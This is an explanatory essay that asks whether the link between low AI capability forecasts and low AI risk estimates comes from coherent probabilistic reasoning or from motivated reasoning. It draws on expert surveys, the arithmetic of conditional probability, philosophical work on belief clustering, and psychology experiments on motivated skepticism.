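# Coherent belief and motivated reasoning as explanations of why low AI capability forecasts go with low AI risk estimates

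## The correlation and its two explanations

People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to stay limited for decades tend to think it poses little danger to humanity, while people who expect very capable AI soon tend to worry more. There are two main explanations for this correlation. One is coherence, meaning that a person's probabilities are consistent with one another. Someone who doubts that powerful AI will arrive should also doubt the disasters that only powerful AI could cause. The other is motivated reasoning, in which the wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. On this explanation, a person doubts that powerful AI will arrive because they dislike the danger and the doubt lets them dismiss it.

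Suppose Marta and Tom both say that AGI is far off and the danger is small. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Marta has followed the field for years and puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at 10%. She thinks AGI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived, and she sees almost no threat from anything weaker, so her risk estimate is 10% of 10%, or 1%. Tom has never worked through any of this. Talk of an AI catastrophe seems hysterical to him and also frightens him a little, so when the subject comes up he says that chatbots can't really think. When pressed, he gives the same numbers as Marta, 10% for AGI and 1% for catastrophe.

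A researcher who surveyed Tom and Marta would get the same answers from both. Those answers wouldn't show who is right, either, since Tom may be right by accident and Marta may have misjudged both of her inputs. The same problem exists among people who are worried about AI. Someone who finds the idea of an apocalypse gripping, or whose job depends on it, could talk themselves into early dates for AGI and give the same answers as a careful forecaster who expects AGI in 2030.

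### What the numbers mean

Marta's 10% is a degree of belief, a measure of how confident she is that AGI will arrive by 2050. It can't be a frequency, because nobody can rerun the century many times and count how often AGI arrives. Roughly, it means she would think £1 a fair price for a ticket that pays £10 if AGI arrives by 2050.

Her other 10% is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true. If A is the arrival of AGI by some date and C is a catastrophe caused by AI, then P(C|A), read "the probability of C given A", is P(A and C) divided by P(A). Out of a hundred equally likely futures, Marta expects AGI to arrive in ten and catastrophe to follow in one of those ten. So P(A) is 10%, P(C|A) is 10%, and P(C), the overall risk, is 1%.

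Researchers use different definitions of A and C. Some define catastrophe as human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human control over the future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses a lower threshold, which is met if more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die before it ends.

Capability forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023. Some forecast "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2047. Others forecast a similar-sounding milestone, the point at which machines could take over every occupation, and their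 combined forecast gave that a 50% chance by 2116. This gap of about 70 years is a good reason not to read too much into anyone's date.

### Field's survey of AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is a small study, but it comes closest to examining which beliefs go together among experts. Field wanted to find the beliefs behind their disagreement about P(doom), slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. The study defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the study. Of those emailed, 111 (roughly 10%)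 responded, and 87 reached the final third of the questionnaire.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field used the language model Claude to extract objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI experts, then reworded the top nine. One statement was that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Four were about the technology: that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves. The other four were that catastrophic risks are overstated, that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, that safety work wastes time, and that some AIs may have welfare that people should care about.

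The answers fell into two clusters. In the first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", people who believed that AIs will have no goals also tended to believe that an off switch will always work and that catastrophic risks are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected AIs to have self-preservation drives also wanted researchers to be concerned.

Forty-two percent agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about. Field describes this belief as highly correlated with the others, and an appendix plots it against them. But the two clusters come from a diagram of the five statements with the strongest correlations, which do not include this one. The group averages give some idea of how this belief relates to views on risk.

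| Average agreement, 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers expect more of current methods and worry more, which fits the usual pattern. However, every average that Field gives for them is a multiple of one seventh, so the group probably had only seven people. The same arithmetic suggests that there were fourteen industry respondents. The comparison between industry and academia is mixed. Industry respondents were the most likely to call the risks overstated and had the least faith in existing methods, which fits the pattern, but they were slightly less likely than academics to say that AGI is too far away. With fourteen people, neither difference is strong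 evidence.

The statement "Too far away to be worth worrying about" also combines a claim about timing with a judgment about whether to worry. Someone who expects AGI in 60 years and wants to start preparing now would have to disagree with it, while someone who expects AGI in 15 years and sees no reason to worry might well agree. Some of its correlation with "risks are overstated" therefore comes from the wording, regardless of what people believe about capabilities.

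The survey's question about timelines asks when people *want* AGI, with options ranging from never building it to building more powerful systems as fast as possible. Respondents in the tool cluster wanted it sooner, but that isn't evidence about when unworried people expect it.

Field's preferred explanation is that many experts are unconcerned because they don't know the safety literature. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

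Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages at random, to test whether reading it would change their mind. One was an argument for concern by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and another was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions barely moved, whichever passage people read. Field suggests that respondents may have been defensive, which would be some evidence for motivated reasoning. A simpler possibility is that a five-minute excerpt contained little that was new to them.

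### Dates and risk in the same person

Ideally, we would have a large sample in which each person gives a date for AGI and a probability of catastrophe. The surveys of 2025 and 2026 seem to have produced just one correlation between the two, in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. They gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The correlation was −0.25, so people who gave later years tended to give lower probabilities.

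The correlation is weak, and with 59 people it is also imprecise, with a standard 95% interval from about −0.48 to just above zero. It is also an odd result for the simplest coherence explanation. Every date fell between 2027 and 2045, while the risk question ran to 2100. People who say 2029 and people who say 2045 should all think AGI is very likely to arrive before the end of the century, so doubts about whether it will arrive can't explain much of the difference in their risk estimates. Something else has to connect the date with the risk, possibly the belief that an early arrival leaves less time to prepare, which would also be coherent.

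Grace and colleagues have far better data. Their main results report dates and risks separately, with a median of 5% for extremely bad long-run outcomes such as human extinction, but the anonymized data are public, so anyone could quickly calculate the correlation. Every participant answered the question about outcomes, and 1,714 answers went into the forecast for high-level machine intelligence. The question about outcomes includes the assumption that such machines will exist, which removes most of the link that coherence would predict. The 1,321 people who also answered a question about extinction without that assumption would give a better comparison.

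### Who ends up in the sample

The summit data also has a selection problem. In a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the writer titotal pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to find AI safety pressing, and so less likely to become leaders in it. This kind of selection can distort the correlation between capability forecasts and risk estimates.

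Recruitment can produce a correlation between early AGI dates and high risk estimates in a survey even when there is none among researchers as a whole. If 500 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI early and 500 expect it late, and half of each group rates the risk high, then the dates and risk estimates are unrelated. Suppose a surveyor who finds respondents partly through a safety fellowship reaches 40% of the researchers who expect AGI early and rate the risk high, but only 10% of everyone else. The sample then has 100 people who expect AGI early and rate the risk high, and 25 with each other combination of views. In this sample, 80% of those who expect AGI early rate the risk high, compared with 50% of those who expect it late, which gives a correlation of 0.3.

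Selection can also weaken or reverse the correlation. A safety conference might attract everyone who expects AGI early, rates the risk high, or both. From the same 1,000 researchers it would draw 750. Half of those who expect AGI early would rate the risk high, as would all of those who expect it late. The correlation between early dates and high risk estimates would then be −0.5, the reverse of the usual pattern. So the summit's figure may understate the link in the wider field as easily as overstate it, and the narrow range of dates makes understatement a bit more likely.

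Comparisons between surveys have a cruder version of the same problem. The median answers at the summit were 2033 for AGI and 25% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 2047 and 5% among the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The correlation across these groups looks strong, but the summit was an event for people who work on existential risk, and Epoch AI calls its forecasters' combination of views fairly common within the AI safety community. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how much self-selection might affect the answers. It put a question adapted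 from the 2023 survey to people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject, and their median answer before the event began was in the 40–60% range.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that general surveys of researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Grace and colleagues did more than most to limit this bias. They offered $50 for taking part, kept the invitation vague, and compared a random sample of those who replied with a sample of those who didn't. Only 15% of the people they contacted took part, but just 7.6% of participants said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive, so the sample was not made up mainly of enthusiasts.

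### Holders of the unusual combinations

People who expect faster AI progress are sometimes more optimistic about its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would manage software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success. The median member of the public expected this by 2037. Yet 69.8% of the superforecasters thought AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 42.0% of the public.

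Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, is a well-known example of someone who has low expectations of AI capabilities but is concerned about the risks. He thinks AI is unlikely to cause human extinction, but he thinks the chance that it causes a catastrophe on the scale of COVID is fairly high. Many researchers who study the present harms of AI hold a milder version of this position. In the survey behind Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation, neither of which requires AGI.

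The combination also appears in Field's sample, where 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those figures add up to 119%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both. Perhaps some of them were thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI. Others may have found it hard to say that researchers shouldn't be concerned about catastrophe.

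Whether someone counts as an exception to the correlation depends a lot on which danger a survey asks about. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public said 35%. On that question, the superforecasters, who expect AI to become more capable than the public does, also expect more harm from it.

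## How coherent beliefs produce the correlation

### The arithmetic behind a risk estimate

An AI catastrophe happens either in a world that has AGI or in a world that doesn't. To get an overall risk, a consistent forecaster adds the probabilities of those two cases. The probability that AGI arrives and causes a catastrophe is P(A) × P(C|A), which follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability that AGI never arrives and weaker AI causes a catastrophe is P(not A) × P(C|not A). So:

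P(C) = P(A) × P(C|A) + P(not A) × P(C|not A)

Suppose Ana gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving this century and Ben gives it 90%. They agree that AGI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and that weaker AI has no chance of causing one. Ana's risk estimate is 20% of 10%, or 2%, and Ben's is 90% of 10%, or 9%. This gap can appear without motivated reasoning by either of them. In a group of people who agree about how dangerous AGI would be and disagree only about how likely it is to arrive, capability forecasts would correlate perfectly with risk estimates.

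The link is weaker if AI short of AGI is dangerous too. If Ana and Ben both thought AI had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe in a world without AGI, Ana's overall risk estimate would be 4.4% and Ben's 9.3%, about twice Ana's instead of four and a half times. The strength of the link depends on how much danger AGI adds, P(C|A) minus P(C|not A). That difference is probably large if catastrophe means human extinction and smaller if it means an accident that kills fifty people. Someone who thought a competent AGI would be safer than the unreliable systems before it would have to lower their risk estimate as their capability forecast went up.

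### The gap that capability forecasts can explain

When the danger from weaker AI is small enough to ignore, Ben's risk divided by Ana's is the ratio of their capability forecasts times the ratio of their conditional risks:

P(C) for Ben / P(C) for Ana = [P(A) for Ben / P(A) for Ana] × [P(C|A) for Ben / P(C|A) for Ana]

Here the capability ratio is 90/20, or 4.5, and the conditional ratio is 1. Nobody can give AGI more than a 100% chance, so a difference in capability forecasts alone can make another person's risk estimate at most five times Ana's. In general, the limit is 1 divided by the lower of the two capability forecasts.

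Suppose Carla's risk estimate is 40%, 20 times Ana's. Even if Carla is certain that AGI is coming, her estimate of the risk if it arrives must be at least four times Ana's. If Ana became certain too, her overall risk estimate would rise only from 2% to 10%.

The limit is loose for people who think AGI is nearly impossible. If someone gives it a 1% chance, their risk estimate could differ from Carla's by a factor of 100 because of capabilities alone. The limit is much tighter for the AI safety leaders at the 2026 summit. They all gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2045, so disagreement about whether it would arrive by 2100 could make one leader's risk estimate at most twice another's.

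### Splitting up the disagreement in a group

For a whole group, logarithms help because they turn multiplication into addition. If the danger from weaker AI is negligible,

log P(C) = log P(A) + log P(C|A).

The spread of a set of numbers can be measured by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The variance of a sum has three parts:

Var[log P(C)] = Var[log P(A)] + Var[log P(C|A)] + 2 Cov[log P(A), log P(C|A)]

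The last part is twice the covariance, which is positive when people with low capability forecasts also tend to have low conditional risks, and zero when the two are uncorrelated. Here are two imaginary groups of 100 people who hold the same range of views in different combinations.

| Chance of AGI | Chance of catastrophe given AGI | Overall risk | People in mixed group | People in aligned group |
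|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 25 | 50 |
| 20% | 40% | 8% | 25 | 0 |
| 80% | 2.5% | 2% | 25 | 0 |
| 80% | 40% | 32% | 25 | 50 |

In base-2 logarithms, where one unit is a doubling, the capability forecasts have a variance of 1 in both groups and the conditional risks have a variance of 4. In the mixed group the covariance is zero, so the risk estimates have a variance of 5. Capability forecasts account for a fifth of the disagreement about risk and conditional risks for the rest. In the aligned group the covariance adds another 4, bringing the variance to 9.

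In both groups, people with lower capability forecasts tend to give lower risk estimates. On the log scale, the correlation is about 0.45 in the mixed group, where people's views on whether AGI will arrive are unrelated to how dangerous they think it would be. In the aligned group it is 1. Multiplication alone would therefore produce a moderate correlation, so finding one in a survey doesn't call for a psychological explanation. Covariance between capability forecasts and conditional risk might call for such an explanation. To measure it, a researcher needs each person's conditional risk estimate as well as their overall one, and has to decide how to handle answers of 0%, since zero has no logarithm.

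### Deadlines

Some of the correlation arises because most surveys ask about catastrophe before a fixed year, often 2100. Someone who expects AGI in 2090 would expect it to have only ten years to cause a catastrophe before that deadline.

Suppose two people are certain that AGI will arrive, and both think that it would then have a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe in each following year. One expects it in 2040, which leaves 60 dangerous years, and their risk by 2100 is about 11%. The other expects it in 2090, and their risk is about 2%. If a survey asked them how likely a catastrophe is by 2100, supposing that AGI arrives this century, they would give those same two answers. They would seem to disagree about how dangerous AGI is when they only disagree about the date. (A person who is unsure of the date would do this calculation for each possible year and weight the results by how likely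 each year is.)

The effect is smaller if most of the danger comes soon after AGI arrives. If all of it came in the first five years, arrival in 2040 and in 2090 would carry the same risk. A survey could avoid this effect by asking about a fixed period after arrival, such as the first 20 years.

### Why clusters of beliefs look suspicious

Without a deadline, it is harder to explain why the same person would give low estimates for both P(A) and P(C|A). The rules of probability allow any combination of the two. A person can consistently think that AGI is very unlikely but would almost certainly kill everyone, or that it is nearly certain but would be harmless.

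In *Why People Are Irrational about Politics*, the philosopher Michael Huemer calls two beliefs logically unrelated if neither would be evidence for or against the other. He points out that many unrelated political beliefs go together anyway. Americans who support gun control, for example, are also more likely to support welfare programs and abortion rights. Some pairs of beliefs are even correlated in the opposite direction from what logic would suggest. Huemer thinks that accepting animal rights should go with opposing abortion, because both require a broad view of which beings have rights, but people who hold one of these views tend to reject the other.

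Hrishikesh Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020), cites a survey of 406 people on nine political claims, in which a single left-right dimension accounted for 44% of the variation in the answers. Applied to AI, the argument that Huemer and Joshi make would go like this:

1. Whether AGI will arrive and how dangerous it would be are unrelated questions.
2. If people answered each question only from the evidence about it, their answers would be uncorrelated, except that people with good judgment might get both right.
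3. Good judgment could produce one cluster of people, around the truth. People with poor judgment would be scattered, because bad guesses don't all miss in the same direction.
4. In fact there are two opposite clusters, one with low answers to both questions and one with high answers to both.
5. So something other than evidence has shaped at least one of the clusters, and people in either cluster should suspect their own.

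Joshi illustrates the third premise with a physics quiz. Physicists would mostly agree with one another, and everyone else would be guessing. If a second large group agreed on the wrong answer to every question, its members would be doing worse than chance, which would need an explanation. The argument counts equally against people who are worried about AI, since on this view a large group with low estimates is a reason to doubt the group with high estimates.

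People in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, have a related warning about "suspicious convergence". Suppose a man who sells AI chips decides that AGI is far off, that it would be harmless, that regulation would achieve nothing and that selling more chips is the best protection against misuse. Any of these might be true, but they are separate questions, and it would be quite a coincidence if the honest answers all suited a chip salesman. Either of his first two beliefs would be enough to dismiss the danger, so he may have been collecting reasons for a conclusion he already held.

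The warning also applies to conclusions that don't change. If someone raises their estimate of the chance of AGI from 20% to 80% after seeing new systems, their overall risk estimate can stay at 2% only if their conditional risk estimate falls from 10% to 2.5%. That fall could be reasonable, perhaps because the new systems also turned out to be easier to control than expected. If they can't give a reason like that, lowering the conditional estimate looks like a way to protect the conclusion.

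### Where the argument from clusters is weak

The argument is much weaker for two beliefs than for nine. If someone answered nine yes-or-no political questions by tossing a coin, their chance of matching either party's full list would be 2 in 512. With two questions, half of all people would match one side or the other by chance. Joshi accepts that the argument against partisans gets stronger as the number of independent issues grows. A correlation across a large population would still need a cause, but an individual who gives low estimates of both AI capability and AI risk has little reason to be embarrassed.

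The third premise also has a problem, because two opposite clusters can form even when nobody is worse than chance, as Brian Hedden shows in *The Rational Partisan*. In his model, some people think for themselves and are slightly better than chance on every question, while others pick one of these people as a leader and copy all of their answers. If each independent thinker has a 60% chance of being right on each question, then on two questions 36% of them will be right about both and 16% will be wrong about both. If many people copied a leader from that 16%, they would form a cluster around two wrong answers, even though their choice of leader was no worse than that of people who followed a luckier one.

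Hedden concludes that finding yourself in a cluster should make you more confident that you are right about everything, because a cluster has probably formed around the truth. But if there are two clusters and you can't tell which one formed around the truth, then under Hedden's model you should be only about 50% confident in your answer to any question that divides them.

The model describes something that probably happens often with AI. Few people have studied both AI capability and AI risk, so many take their answers from a writer or scientist they trust. If that person gives low estimates for both, their readers will too. This produces the correlation without any wish for AI to be safe, although that wish might influence whom people trust.

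Distrust can have the same effect. Finnur Dellsén argues in *Interthematic Polarization* that if you think someone is wrong about one subject, you have some reason to doubt them on an unrelated one. They may reason badly in general, or get their information from a source that misleads them about both. Someone who thinks an AI company's chief executive is wrong to predict AGI by 2030 may reasonably discount the executive's warnings about extinction, while someone who finds the prediction convincing has a reason to take them more seriously.

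Dellsén's argument depends on the first judgment being reasonable. If Tom, the man from the first section who finds the subject frightening, doubts AI capabilities because he wants to, he can distrust everyone who disagrees with him, and each further step will be logical. The original bias would then also affect his estimate of conditional risk. A sound link between two beliefs therefore doesn't show whether the first was formed honestly.

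### Honest reasons for both numbers to be low

The first premise, that the two questions are unrelated, is probably the weakest for AI. Joshi gives the example of an engineer who has the wrong figure for the moon's gravity and therefore gets every calculation about a landing wrong. Her errors all go in the same direction because they have one source, which is not suspicious. Joshi also accepts that if one principle lies behind all the disagreements between two sides, their clustering raises no special problem. Here there are only two beliefs to connect, so one principle could easily lie behind both.

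One possible cause of the correlation is doubt that intelligence confers much power. Someone with this view thinks that even a brilliant AI would need money, materials and people's cooperation to do anything drastic, so they give a lower estimate of the risk if advanced AI is built. They may also give a lower capability forecast. Many arguments for early AGI assume that AI will speed up AI research, but they may think that research depends more on chips and slow experiments than on cleverness.

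Expecting the world to change slowly can also lead to both low capability forecasts and low risk estimates. If AI takes decades to learn the practical side of most jobs, AGI will come late. If dangerous abilities also develop gradually, people will see small failures and fix them before a large one happens.

Some people distrust long arguments. A case for AGI by 2035 with six steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has a 26% chance of being right in full. The same reasoning would lower their confidence in a six-step case for catastrophe after AGI. This reasoning can go wrong because an outcome may not depend on a single argument. If there are three independent ways for AGI to cause a catastrophe and each has a 10% chance, the total chance of catastrophe is 27%. The argument that AGI will be safe may also have many steps, and a person who counts the steps only in arguments for danger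 isn't applying the principle fairly.

Each of these ideas has an opposite that raises both capability forecasts and risk estimates. For example, people who think intelligence gave humans control of the planet tend to expect AI to speed up its own development, and they also have a reason to fear what it could do afterwards. So worried people's high forecasts and high risk estimates can also come from a shared belief rather than motivated reasoning.

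There is some evidence that the two sides disagree about basic premises like these. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, used several language models to break down arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast into definitions, facts, causal claims and moral claims. It traced the disagreement about existential risk to causal claims about design and emergence in complex systems (roughly, whether a system's behavior comes from what its designers intended or develops in ways nobody planned). It found little disagreement about moral values. But podcast guests give reasons they are willing to defend in public, so a guest with a hidden motive would also give respectable reasons.

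A survey could test whether a belief in slow change is a common cause of low capability forecasts and low risk estimates by asking people how strongly they hold that belief. If it lowers both and nothing else connects them, the two should be uncorrelated among people who hold the belief equally strongly. If they are still correlated, something else must be linking them. The test could identify the belief as a common cause, but it couldn't show why people hold it.

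### *AI as Normal Technology* as a test case

The best-known attempt to build a whole outlook on a premise of this kind is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) presents whether AI is normal as the fundamental question in the debate. If Thompson is right, a person's answer to that question could be the single principle that Joshi's argument allows for.

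The economic half of the essay distinguishes new AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the slow process of people and organizations changing how they work. Methods can improve quickly while products and work practices lag far behind. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to get much benefit from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganize the work. Epic, a health software company, built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

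On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and think people can stop capable systems from gaining much power. Companies can audit and monitor AI, limit what it has access to, and build in automatic cut-offs like those that stock exchanges use. Before an organization trusts a system with important decisions, the system has to perform well on less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws on the way, people would take it back for repairs long before they let it run a factory.

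They also think that AI will not be much more capable than people who have AI to help them. For example, they predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, AI will be much easier to control than a system that could outthink everyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities because they think estimates of AI risk have no solid basis, so nobody can put their views into the formula and check the result. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developer's or user's intent with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. A risk can be speculative in this sense without having a low probability. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is zero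 and a 20% chance that it is 50% should put the overall risk at 10%. The low conditional risk therefore has to come from Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about control.

Whether the essay contains one premise that lowers both numbers depends on what A stands for. If A is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, the essay gives little reason for a low P(A). *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in September 2025, says their slow timelines don't depend on AI capabilities hitting a wall. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan described a fairly near future where chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. The post's author found it hard to see how such systems wouldn't be AGI, or close to it. On this definition, Narayanan and Kapoor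 look like exceptions to the correlation, because they seem to expect very capable AI but give low estimates of catastrophic risk.

If A is AI that far surpasses people who have AI tools, the premise does lower both numbers. If the premise is true, such systems are unlikely or impossible, and the systems that do get built are easier to control. The premise also lowers both numbers if A means that AI has taken over most of the economy's work, because slow adoption delays this by decades and gives people time to correct mistakes. The same person could therefore fit the usual pattern in one survey but not in another that defines A differently.

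Even then, the premise explains only part of the correlation. According to the guide, the economic and safety arguments are "largely different" once a reader accepts a few premises, mainly that superintelligence is impossible or makes no sense as a concept. Narayanan and Kapoor write that it is coherent to accept one set of arguments and not the other. A person could agree that AI will spread slowly and still doubt that companies under competitive pressure will bother with audits and cut-offs. The original essay also leaves out military AI, where the pressure to skip precautions may be strongest.

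Yet the guide also warns against looking for a middle ground between the essay and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superintelligent, because the two rest on such different ideas of how technology affects society that mixing them may produce contradictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong, and that wholesale error is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. This fits a shared premise better than two separate arguments. In their view, the main limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, in institutions and the physical world, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. This premise supports both slow change and human control, and if it were false, both conclusions would be in doubt. It seems to be an honest common cause, though only a partial one, because the case for low risk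 also requires people to use the controls they have.

Readers don't always separate the arguments as carefully as Narayanan and Kapoor do. The guide describes a surge of interest in the essay after OpenAI released GPT-5. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that disappointment with the model had won some people over, which they found strange because their argument didn't depend on one model's abilities. These readers may have treated "AI isn't improving much" and "AI isn't dangerous" as a single belief. The guide also mentions people in charge of AI strategy at various companies who already held similar views but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype. The essay gave them a framework that supported their intuitions, which may have come from watching AI projects struggle at work or from wishful thinking. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique published a year after the essay, suggests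 that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and the critique's author admits to being one of them.

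## How motivated reasoning produces the correlation

Wanting AI to be harmless can lead someone to the same low capability forecasts and risk estimates as an honest belief that the world changes slowly. Psychologists have studied how such wishes affect beliefs for decades, and much of their work builds on *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990).

### Wanting to be right and wanting a particular answer

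Kunda distinguishes two goals people can have when they reason. An accuracy goal is to reach the right answer, whatever it turns out to be, while a directional goal is to reach a particular answer. Psychologists usually reserve the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where the directional goal is stronger.

People often reason with less bias when they are motivated to be accurate. For example, those who expect to justify their judgments to others tend to rely less on first impressions and stereotypes. But in experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, this happened only when people knew, before they saw the evidence, that they would have to justify their judgments. A survey that asks people to think carefully about AI may therefore come too late to undo the effects of years of one-sided reading.

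A directional goal can also make people think hard, but they look for facts and rules that support the answer they want. Kunda gives the example of someone who wants to believe they will do well academically and so remembers more of their past successes than their failures.

In Kunda's account, however, people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They have an "illusion of objectivity" because they don't notice that they have used only part of what they know, or that they would have used a different part if they had wanted a different conclusion. Motivated reasoning depends on this illusion. Someone who realized they thought AGI was far off only because the alternative scared them would probably stop finding the thought reassuring.

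However, Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people will sometimes knowingly hold a belief that goes beyond their evidence if they think it is morally better to believe it. Someone who thinks that taking AGI seriously means doing marketing for AI companies might readily admit to this kind of bias.

Most motivated skeptics have some good arguments, so the quality of a skeptic's arguments is a poor guide to whether their reasoning is motivated.

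### From an unwelcome conclusion to a low forecast

Tom, who finds the subject frightening, gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving and put the overall risk of catastrophe at 1%. Suppose that without this fear he would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did. His overall risk estimate would then have been 5%.

Motivated reasoning starts with a conclusion that someone doesn't want to accept. Tom doesn't want to accept the danger itself. Someone who distrusts government might instead want to avoid the regulation that the danger would require, and an engineer at an AI company might want to avoid feeling guilty about their work.

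Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested whether people who dislike a remedy become less willing to believe in the problem, an effect they call "solution aversion". In one experiment in *Solution Aversion* (2014), Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and a proposed policy. When the policy was government regulation, such as a carbon tax, 22% of the Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When the policy relied on the free market and green technology, 55% did. Democrats answered about the same either way. But in another experiment, supporters of gun control played down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

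Campbell and Kay randomly assigned which policy each participant read about, so the Republicans' earlier views about the climate can't explain the difference. Distrust might explain some of it, because a Republican who reads a text recommending a carbon tax may suspect that an activist wrote it and discount the facts as well. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a proposed solution can change what people believe about the size of a problem. People often hear about AI catastrophe together with a call for a pause or an international treaty, so the same could easily happen with AI. A researcher could test this by giving everyone the same forecast of AGI and varying only the remedy.

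Tom's next step is to look for a premise to reject. His 5% depends on two numbers, and he needs to lower only one. An experiment by Ginossar and Trope, which Kunda describes, suggests how he might do this. Participants read that a witness had identified the car in a hit-and-run accident as a green cab. They also learned how reliable the witness was and what share of cabs were green, called the base rate. Most people ignore the base rate. But participants who were asked to answer as if they were the green cab company's lawyer used it, and gave much lower estimates when it was low. Kunda points out that the "lawyers" may simply have thought harder, since the design can't show whether they would have ignored a base rate that hurt their case.

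Tom can find a base rate too. AI researchers have been predicting human-level machines since the 1950s and 1960s, and the early predictions were wrong. That is a legitimate reason for caution in anyone's forecast. But Tom would be biased if he considered track records only for predictions he dislikes.

### Stricter tests for bad news

Tom will also have to deal with evidence that AI is becoming more capable. Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992) that people examine unwelcome evidence more strictly. They told participants that a saliva test would show whether they had an enzyme deficiency. Some were told that the test strip would turn green if they had it, and others that it would turn green if they didn't. The psychologist Dan Gilbert explains, in a passage that appears in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred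 Conclusions*, that the strip was ordinary paper and never changed color. So everyone saw the same result, which was good news for the first group and bad news for the second.

The people who got bad news took about half a minute longer to accept the result. About half of them retested the strip in some way, compared with about a fifth of the people who got good news. In a follow-up, those who got bad news thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that could have spoiled the test, and rated it as less accurate.

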